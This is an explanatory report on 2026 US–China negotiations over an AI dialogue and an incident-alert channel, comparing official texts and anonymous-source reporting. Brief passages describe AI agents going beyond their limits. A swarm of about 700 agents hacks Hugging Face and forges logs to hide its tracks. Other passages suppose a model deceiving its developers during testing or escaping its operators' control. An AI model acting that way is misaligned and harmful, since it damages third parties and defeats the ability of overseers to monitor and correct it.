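# US–China talks on an AI incident-response framework before the November 2026 Shenzhen summit

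## How AI came onto the US–China agenda

In September 2026 the United States and China announced that they would set up a direct line for warning each other of serious artificial intelligence (AI) incidents and hold regular government talks on AI. According to press reports, officials and specialists below ministerial level then held technical talks to settle the details. They were working towards a November meeting between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. "Framework" is a loose name for the plans for incident response, information exchange and regular dialogue, not the title of a signed text.

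The United States and China compete hard in AI and build the world's most capable systems. Before 2026, their governments had held only one formal meeting on AI risks, in Geneva in 2024.

### A dialogue, a channel and an agreement

News coverage tends to conflate dialogues, channels and agreements. A dialogue is a series of meetings where officials compare views without committing to anything more than attending. A channel is a line of communication that stays open between meetings, with a known person or office on each side. An agreement is a commitment about conduct, which two governments can make without a dialogue or a channel.

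The September announcement covered a dialogue and a channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent distinguished between them in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the dialogue to let the two sides compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel has the narrower purpose of carrying alerts about serious incidents. Bessent spoke of "superintelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, though elsewhere the word means AI far more capable than people. Washington therefore calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

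In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm because it is misused, malfunctions or acts outside its operators' control. The two governments have not published an agreed definition, and their choice of one would affect which events a framework covers.

Diplomats would class an incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that is meant to reduce misreading between rivals. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the two sides can begin without trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

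Talks between governments, such as these, are called Track One. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track Two talks involve only private experts.

### Who handles the subject

Bessent leads the talks for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng has been his counterpart in China. Both came to AI through trade. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the agencies on each side, Bessent leads because the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had assigned to him. The US Treasury has not traditionally worked on AI, and Bessent's staff is small. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body of about two dozen members, and oversees finance, domestic commerce and the trade negotiations with Washington.

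Beijing took some time to choose a lead for the talks. In early May 2026, Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that Bessent was leading the American side and that China had not yet named a counterpart. Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had been the Chinese official involved until then, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

Neither Bessent nor He runs an office that can examine an AI model. In Washington, that expertise is mostly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. The nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes. Several of its members test models, but the association does no testing under its own name. Asia Society uses the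 term "expertise-authority gap" for this separation between the people who can evaluate models and the people with power. The gap is wider in China because the foreign and commerce ministries, which usually provide the negotiators, cannot direct the security services, the military or the economic planners.

### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

AI entered the leaders' formal business on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden hosted Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. (A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting. Each side writes its own, and comparing the two is often the best evidence an outsider has.) The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest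 deliverable", meaning a modest example of the results that officials prepare in advance for leaders to announce. Neither side had explained what form the talks would take, and Carnegie found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, but China's state news agency put the agreement in a headline, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

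Each government published its own account afterwards. The White House (2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange in which the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China sternly protested American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI sector and called for the United Nations to lead AI governance. Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

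In late August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing. According to a Chinese state media report carried by China Daily, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House readout (2024) mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk, and the second round never took place.

The usual explanation is that the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls on AI chips lifted. Rush Doshi, who negotiated for the Biden administration, makes much the same complaint, according to The Decoder's summary. Asia Society, by contrast, holds that both sides staffed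 the talks with generalists.

The published delegation lists don't fully match either version. A diplomat led the Chinese team, but the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator all sent people. The public complaints about who came to Geneva are also mostly from Americans. The choice of delegates may explain why the meeting achieved little, and perhaps why Biden's last eight months in office passed without another. The lack of meetings after January 2025 has a simpler explanation. Sullivan says the incoming Trump team was advised to resume the dialogue and "didn't seem particularly interested in it", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report.

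The Biden period left one piece of agreed language. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, 2024). Dawn reported that China's summary made the same point. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before, and presented it as a basic principle to build on. He added that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. When asked for any assurance that Trump would carry the understanding forward, he answered "No, obviously not", according to the White House transcript (2024).

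The Lima sentence was an agreement in the sense above, but a limited one. It had no verification mechanism, no definition of control and no follow-up meeting. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### Why the Trump administration changed its mind

For most of Trump's first year back in office, American officials' dealings with China on AI focused mainly on which chips US firms could sell and to whom. That changed in the spring of 2026, and most accounts credit the change to Claude Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) built by the American company Anthropic. It could find software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that it could reportedly turn such flaws into working attacks, and that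 Anthropic allowed only its own researchers and a few vetted outsiders to use it. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

Holding back an American model does little good if a Chinese one can do the same things a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Mythos, and CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 as about eight months behind the American frontier. On those estimates, criminals or terrorists who could not get the American tool would soon find a substitute. Even an administration that wants above all to stay ahead therefore has a reason to talk to Beijing, which explains Bessent's emphasis that spring on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors".

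On 24 April a US Treasury official told the press that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported plans for recurring talks on subjects that included models behaving unexpectedly and autonomous weapons. Asked the next day who would lead the talks for Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had no information to give. Reuters reported that by 10 May US officials previewing the trip were listing AI alongside Iran, Taiwan and nuclear weapons (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026). Officials also told the Los Angeles Times about quiet discussions of an emergency channel for AI, four months before either government announced an AI hotline.

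### What the Beijing summit did

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two governments published no joint text on AI, and attendees and their spokespeople described the result differently.

Treasury Secretary Bessent was the most definite of the Americans. He told CNBC during the summit that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He later ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

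Trump was vaguer when asked on Fox News whether the leaders had agreed on any guardrails. He replied "We talked about it", then said that guardrails are hard to propose between competitors, and then that "we want to have some guardrails". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives the exchange at length.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, dated 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

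Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a press briefing that the leaders had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, as translated in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The official English version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), says they agreed "to hold dialogue", which could mean a standing institution or a single conversation.

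Later reports also differed on whether the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue. In June, Tian reported in the South China Morning Post that they had agreed to establish a dialogue mechanism (*World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also treated the launch as agreed. Lim and Kok wrote in the Straits Times in September that the idea had only been "discussed" in Beijing and not formalised.

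These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bessent's remarks support Guo's main point, that the leaders agreed, at least orally, that their governments would talk. But no published document set out an agenda, a date or a list of participants, and the White House never listed the agreement in writing among the summit's results. It is probably fairest to say that the leaders agreed in principle, without terms. On the available record, the May agreement covered only a dialogue. Officials had discussed an emergency channel beforehand, but neither government announced one.

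Bessent's timetable of eight weeks from the summit ran out in mid-July with no meeting. On 21 July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters and its five unnamed sources, reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to the United States.

### The leaders' calendar for 2026

Trump and Xi had an unusual number of occasions to meet in 2026, partly because each country was hosting a major summit. Regular meetings give officials deadlines, and the AI talks moved to this calendar:

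- Beijing, 13–15 May: Trump's state visit, where the leaders agreed in principle to government talks on AI.
- Washington, September: Xi's return visit, planned for the 24th, where the leaders agreed on the AI alert system.
- Shenzhen, 18–19 November: the APEC summit, with China as host, where Bessent expected the leaders to advance the new dialogue.
- Miami, December: the G20 summit of large economies, with the United States as host, the last scheduled occasion of the year.

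### The summer of 2026

In July, between the first two of those meetings, an autonomous swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, had warned in May that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If the swarm had hacked a Chinese bank or power grid, officials in Beijing would have had to decide very quickly whether it was an accident or an act of the US government, and they would have had no agreed way to ask Washington.

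American policy was shifting too. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks. The scheme is voluntary, but according to a commentary from Brookings, another Washington think tank, it gave the administration something to bring to a meeting with China. Meanwhile, relations over AI were getting worse. Early in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often to copy its abilities cheaply. Beijing called the charge groundless.

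The talks went ahead anyway. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. He told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might next meet in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work.

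## What the two governments said on the record

Washington and Beijing have published very little about the AI talks under their own names. For the weeks between the New York talks and the Shenzhen summit, the record consists mainly of Bessent's comments to reporters, a Chinese readout, a ministry briefing, one short clause in each government's summary of the September summit, and a passage in a November speech by Bessent. Because there is so little text, small differences in wording matter more than usual.

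### The New York proposal

Bessent brought Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, to the talks on 20 September, and He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. JPMorgan took no part in the talks. It had lent the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown Manhattan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Lower-ranking teams continued the talks into Monday.

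Bessent's notification proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and told reporters it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" with each other.

"National security event" is the closest any official has come in public to defining a threshold, but the term is loose. Each government decides for itself what affects its national security, so the country that had the incident would also decide whether to report it. An AI agent that broke into a foreign power grid would qualify under almost any definition. A model that helped a gang rob a bank might not, and a model that deceived its developers during testing without harming anyone outside the company is even harder to classify.

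Less than two weeks before the proposal, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. A notification system is compatible with that view, because neither side would have to build less. Each would only have to tell the other when something had gone badly wrong.

Greer said that the talks excluded export controls, the American restrictions on selling AI chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China. Stanciuc notes that this is the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese delegation had used the 2024 AI meeting in Geneva to protest about it. Excluding export controls made a narrow agreement on incidents easier to reach, but removed one of Beijing's main reasons for talking to Washington about AI. The Chinese side therefore had to want the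 channel for its own sake or to help the wider summit.

Chinese officials did not respond to the proposal in public at first. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI was among the subjects. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its headline and its last sentence, which records that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". It describes the exchanges on trade as "candid, in-depth and constructive". It does not address notification, incidents or a channel. Beijing nevertheless agreed to a channel within a week.

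On 24 September, the day Xi met Trump in Washington, China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks as part of the trade negotiations. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had held "their first dialogue" on AI under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism, the series of trade talks that had just completed its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A foreign ministry official had led the Chinese side at the earlier AI talks in Geneva.

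The people who speak for the two countries on AI also have to settle tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, and a quarrel over any of those could use up the time and goodwill that the AI talks need. The tariff truce was due to end on 10 November, but Trump and Xi extended it by two months, to January, at their September summit. On a video call with He Lifeng in early November, Greer urged China to carry out its past commitments on farm purchases and critical minerals, while China complained about American trade restrictions, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*.

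### The two September texts

After Xi's visit of 23–25 September, each government published its own list of results, which included a clause on AI. The leaders issued no joint statement on AI. The White House published its list first, late on Friday night, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list followed on Saturday 26 September, and its English version is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

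A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the two clauses in full. They differ as follows:

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
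| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The two sides "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The clauses follow the same order and share most of their words, including the stiff phrase "bilateral communication channel". Officials probably agreed on the English wording, and each side then adjusted its own copy. If so, the clause is firmer evidence of agreement than the May summit produced. The leaders' agreement on AI in May was known mainly from what a few officials said afterwards, whereas in September both governments put the same two things in writing within a day of each other.

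#### SI and AI

The most visible difference between the two governments' accounts, though probably the least important, is what they call AI. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to it as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also presented the name as something Trump and Xi had agreed. But the Chinese government's list uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials kept to that term in the weeks that followed. No published source establishes whether Xi agreed out of courtesy and his officials then ignored it, or the White House overstated what he had said.

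A channel for "SI incidents" would leave out most of the accidents that worry officials today if "SI" meant superintelligence in the older sense. Trump removed most of the doubt about its meaning on 29 September, when he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The different names would become a real problem only if the governments wanted to sign a single document, because they would have to pick one or print both.

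#### Established, or to be established

The two governments' positions on whether the dialogue already existed are closer than their wording suggests. According to the American account, it existed by 25 September, and Bessent had told reporters the same thing five days earlier. The Chinese phrase, that the sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue, could mean that it had been set up or that it still had to be. But both clauses refer to a "next" exchange, which implies a previous one, and He Yadong said at his briefing that the Chinese side counted the AI discussion in New York as the first dialogue.

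The two governments had not necessarily established much. They had held one conversation at the end of a round of trade talks, and neither clause specifies the dialogue's chair, members, agenda beyond "risks and benefits", or schedule after November. China's position on 29 September was that it was willing to continue exchanges through the government dialogue on AI, according to the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026).

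The two governments' verbs about the channel match, apart from their tense. Both governments agreed to establish it, and neither claimed that it was open. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also uses the future tense in its summary: a channel "will also be set up". Neither clause includes a date. The only deadline in the AI language applies to the next meeting of the dialogue, so a government could fully meet it without the channel being set up.

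Some of the first news coverage did not separate the channel from the dialogue. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two sides would set up a communication mechanism for AI incidents "to discuss related risks and benefits". In both official clauses, risks and benefits are topics for the dialogue, and the only topic given for the channel is "incidents".

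#### By November, or in November

Read strictly, an exchange due "by November" should take place before November begins, so one held at the Shenzhen summit on 18–19 November would be late under the American text but on time under the Chinese one. People often use "by November" more loosely, to mean no later than that month. On 20 September, Bessent estimated that the dialogue might next meet in about two months, which would be around the week of the summit and fits the Chinese wording better. When he spoke again on 10 November, he looked ahead to Shenzhen as the place where the dialogue would advance and gave no sign that anyone had missed a deadline. The difference in wording is probably due to careless drafting, but it affects how strictly anyone can hold the two governments to the date. The only reading that comfortably satisfies both texts is a meeting before the end of November.

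#### What the clauses leave out

Neither AI clause contains the word "framework" or "hotline", and "framework" appears nowhere in the Chinese list. Press reports in October used "framework" for the package under negotiation. Journalists made the comparison with the Cold War, and Berkowitz attributes the phrase "red telephone" only to "some" who had likened the channel to one. The official wording would fit a telephone line between the two leaders or an email address in each capital equally well.

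More importantly, the agreed clause omits both the notification and the threshold that Bessent had proposed. He had asked that each side notify the other when an incident amounted to a national security event. The clause provides for a means of communication but leaves open whether either side must use it. Berkowitz wrote that day that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give.

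The clause is consistent with two plausible explanations. Beijing may have accepted the idea of a line without promising to report its own accidents through it. Or the negotiators, with less than a week between the New York talks and publication, may have run out of time and left the details to specialists.

The AI clause also omits export controls, as does the rest of the Chinese list. Beijing therefore agreed to a dialogue and a channel without any published concession on chips, which is a change from Geneva. However, the list also includes things China wanted for other reasons, such as a reciprocal tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods, and outsiders cannot tell what Chinese negotiators traded for what.

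Neither clause limits what anyone may build. In the weeks before the summit, the heads of several American AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for tighter regulation of frontier AI, and Amodei had argued that this would need cooperation with China. Both governments initially rejected deliberate restrictions, each suspecting that the other would gain. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The two governments could agree on a channel for reporting incidents without either giving way on restrictions.

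### The military memorandum

In a final paragraph after the eight numbered items on the Chinese list, the two armed forces are to conclude a memorandum of understanding "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them, and to keep looking for the remains of missing American servicemembers in China. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what the parties intend to do, usually without legal force. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) describes an agreement "to sign" the memorandum, so it was still unsigned on 26 September.

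This would work differently from the incident channel in almost every respect that matters. The two are easy to confuse because the announcements came out together, both concern communication in an emergency, and Wu put them in the same opening sentence.

The memorandum is between armed forces and concerns military crises, whatever their cause, so it would apply to a collision between two warships even if no computer were involved. The incident channel is between governments and came out of talks led by trade and finance officials. It covers AI incidents, including civilian ones such as an AI system crashing a payments network. The militaries have also promised a document, while neither AI clause mentions one. The channel could rest on an exchange of letters, an unpublished protocol, or a pair of telephone numbers.

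Some incidents could fall under both lines, such as an autonomous drone straying across a boundary because its software failed, or an AI agent breaking into a military network without orders from anyone. The published texts don't specify which line should carry the warning in such cases. The choice could be especially hard in China, where the ministries that normally negotiate with Washington cannot direct the military, according to Asia Society's guide. A message sent to the wrong office could sit there for hours while another part of the same government decided how to respond. Neither government has explained whether or how the two lines would connect.

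### What Chinese leaders added

At his meeting with Trump on 24 September, Xi said that the two sides could keep discussing AI's risks and benefits, and that they could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The first part of the sentence matches the clause published two days later. The second part concerns people who use AI to do harm. Xi did not mention AI systems that malfunction or act outside their operators' control in that sentence. One remark is weak evidence of Beijing's position, but an incident channel limited to misuse would be much narrower than one that also covered accidents, and the word "incidents" in the agreed text does not show which Beijing had in mind.

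A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke more broadly. On 23 October he told two American visitors, Asia Society co-chair John Thornton and New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well and to keep it "under human control". He wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

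That goes well beyond the September text, which contains no rules or standards. It also differs from Bessent's proposal for an alert channel, which would be a private arrangement between two rivals who expect accidents. Rules that apply to everyone would need other countries and probably an international body, and China had already argued in Geneva that the United Nations should lead. Wang, a senior Chinese official, did treat loss of human control as a problem both countries share, but he did not mention the incident channel in the remarks Xinhua reported.

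### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plans in a speech in New York eight days before the APEC summit. He was speaking at a gala dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. The Treasury released the speech as prepared for delivery, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises that text.

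Bessent's remarks were mostly about trade. He wanted the United States to produce more of what it consumes and China to consume more of what it produces, and he cited the 1784 voyage of the first American merchant ship to reach Canton. In a short passage on AI near the end, he said that the United States, at Trump's direction, had begun a new dialogue with China on superintelligence, and he described what he expected from it.

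One expectation was an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was new, since the September clause refers only to exchanging views on risks and benefits. Comparing testing methods is a more specific and technical task, and would need people from CAISI and the Chinese institutes as well as trade officials. The phrase covers sharing methods, such as how to test whether a model can attack computer networks. Bessent did not offer to share the results of such tests, much less allow the other country's experts to examine the model. Even the exchange of methods could be limited, because some are sensitive. For example, a rival could learn what to train for from a good test of whether a model can find software flaws.

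Bessent also said the two sides expect to exchange best practices on testing models and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Some summaries instead present human command as a separate principle on which the two countries agree. The speech covers far more ground than the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, but it is weaker because it commits nobody to anything in particular.

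According to Newsroom America, Bessent said the channel would allow either nation to "promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models". "Its" most naturally refers to the country sending the alert, in which case each government would report on AI systems developed in its own country. This is sensible because the developer's government is likely to learn first that a model has escaped control, but these incidents are also more embarrassing to report than ones involving the other country's models. The wording allows alerts but does not require them. It also leaves unclear whose model it would be if an incident were caused by a Chinese model running on servers in a third country, or by an American model that a foreign criminal had altered.

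The accounts differ on whether the two sides had agreed to set up the channel or only expected to. Newsroom America's summary lists the channel, along with the exchange on testing, among the things the two sides "expect". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* says they "had agreed to establish" it. The September texts support the second account, because in them both governments agree to set up a channel and only expect the exchange on testing. More than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent was still describing the channel as something to set up.

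He said "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and warned that their interests and approaches would not always converge. He wanted them to show that they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He made no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. Trump had just told CBS that he did not mind guardrails but did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Chinese government had the same policy on slowing development, and its foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow frontier models in September.

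It is less clear how much of the passage reached a Chinese audience. Xinhua's report on the dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covers the AI passage in one sentence about a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. It changes "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and leaves out both the alert channel and the exchange on testing. Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse details that an American had announced, but the report covers several speakers in a few hundred words, and Sedensky, writing for the Associated Press from the same ballroom, did not mention AI at all. Shi and Liu also describe the two countries as "currently establishing" the dialogue, which is closer to China's September wording than to the American wording.

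China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. He argued for working together on AI governance, saying that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge" but that "none can be resolved without it". His answer was friendly but general. The specific expectations on the record by that evening, about testing, human judgment and prompt alerts, all came from Bessent.

### Commitments, expectations and gaps

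The table below shows the position on 10 November. "Committed" means that a government had published an intention to do something, though none of these commitments was legally binding. "Expected" means that Bessent had described a step in his speech but Beijing had not confirmed it in the September text.

| Matter | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Committed | Both September texts |
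| A further exchange in, or by, November 2026 | Committed | Both September texts |
| A bilateral channel for AI incidents | Committed, with no opening date | Both September texts |
| A military memorandum on crisis communication | Committed separately, to sign "as soon as possible" | Chinese September text |
| Comparing ways to test models before release | Expected | Bessent's speech |
| Comparing ways to keep human judgment in command | Expected | Bessent's speech |
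| Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models | Expected | Bessent's speech |
| Threshold for an alert | Unstated | Bessent used "national security events" in September and "serious incidents" in November; the agreed clause has only "incidents" |
| Staffing | Unstated | Neither AI clause names an office, a contact person or hours of operation |
| Duty to send an alert | Unstated | The agreed clause provides a channel but no rule for using it |
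| Duties after an alert | Unstated | Neither AI clause mentions replying, sharing evidence, helping or holding back from retaliation |

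## What unnamed sources said about the talks

The two governments had promised a dialogue and a channel without explaining how either would work. Between the September and November summits, much of the further detail came from people who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

### The October report

In October the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US and China were holding technical talks to settle a package covering incident response, information exchange and regular dialogue. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also ran the story on 23 October as *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

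According to the subheading, the two sides were discussing how to make AI cooperation "a potential deliverable" for the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, cautious wording that left open whether the summit would produce any. The headline referred to a "race to shape" the agenda, which also suggests that the two sides had not yet agreed on what to discuss, with less than four weeks to go.

Part of this was already public. In late September, news organisations widely covered the agreement on the channel, for example in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By 21 September, Bessent had said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and a way of communicating about incidents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). The October sources added that specialists were working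 on the details, that the package included an exchange of information, and that the leaders might have something to announce.

The credibility of the unnamed sources depends partly on how accurate such sources had been before. Reuters had published several earlier stories about the same talks using the same kind of source, and those stories can be checked against the New York meeting of 20 September.

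### What Reuters' sources expected

Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that China had suggested a formal mechanism for AI dialogue, led by Bessent and the vice finance minister Liao Min. If so, the dialogue was at least partly China's idea, though Bessent later presented the notification system as an American one.

In July, Reuters reported that five people expected the talks in September. The story, which AsiaOne carried in full as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), gives more detail about its sourcing than most. All five sources expected the talks before Xi's visit, though the dates were not final. Four said Bessent would lead for the United States. Three said the agenda, location and other participants were still undecided. Only one described Beijing's thinking, saying that Chinese authorities would spend another month deciding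 which officials to send and that they wanted technical rather than political discussions.

Neither government confirmed any of this. The White House, the State Department, the Treasury and the Chinese ministries Reuters contacted did not immediately reply. When Fox Business asked Bessent about the talks that day, he complained instead about finding "watermarks" of American language models in Chinese ones.

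Reuters published a more detailed story in early September, citing two people briefed on the planning. The Jerusalem Post ran the longest version, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, dated 5 September. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), dated 7 September, is the same story, so it adds no independent confirmation.

One of the two sources said Washington hoped to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The source said Washington was also worried that a Chinese model might soon match Mythos at hacking, and that it intended to raise distillation. In June, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's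 model Fable to help build its K3 model.

Self-policing would have put most of the work on companies. A company can see how customers use its models and may notice preparations for an attack before any government does. The idea also suited an administration that was urging other G20 members that week to take a hands-off approach to regulation. But it would have required American companies to share security information with Chinese companies that Washington was accusing of copying their models. The source's description also does not make clear whether the companies would have warned each other directly or through their governments.

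Another limit is that a company, or a government with a hotline, can only share a warning about an attack it has noticed. In the Hugging Face attack in July, the agents forged logs to cover their tracks, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The second source said He Lifeng could lead for China, but Beijing might instead choose Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also take part, the source said. The choice of lead mattered because Ding would probably have made the talks a matter of technology policy, while He Lifeng was already running the trade negotiations. Both sources warned that the agenda and the participants could still change.

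### How the predictions compare with 20 September

| What sources told Reuters | Sources | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit on the 24th | Five, in July | Correct |
| The talks would come in mid-September | Two, in September | Roughly correct: 20 September |
| Bessent would lead for the United States | Four in July, two in September | Correct |
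| The talks would deal only with AI | Two, in September | Wrong: AI was one subject in a round of trade talks |
| He Lifeng could lead for China, or possibly Ding Xuexiang | One, in September | He led |
| Kratsios and Yin could attend | One, in September | Unconfirmed: the officials named beside Bessent and He were the trade negotiators Greer and Li |
| Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks and self-policing by laboratories | One, in September | Unconfirmed: Bessent announced a proposal for incident alerts |
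| China wanted technical rather than political talks | One, in July | Unconfirmed, and hard to square with a delegation of trade officials |

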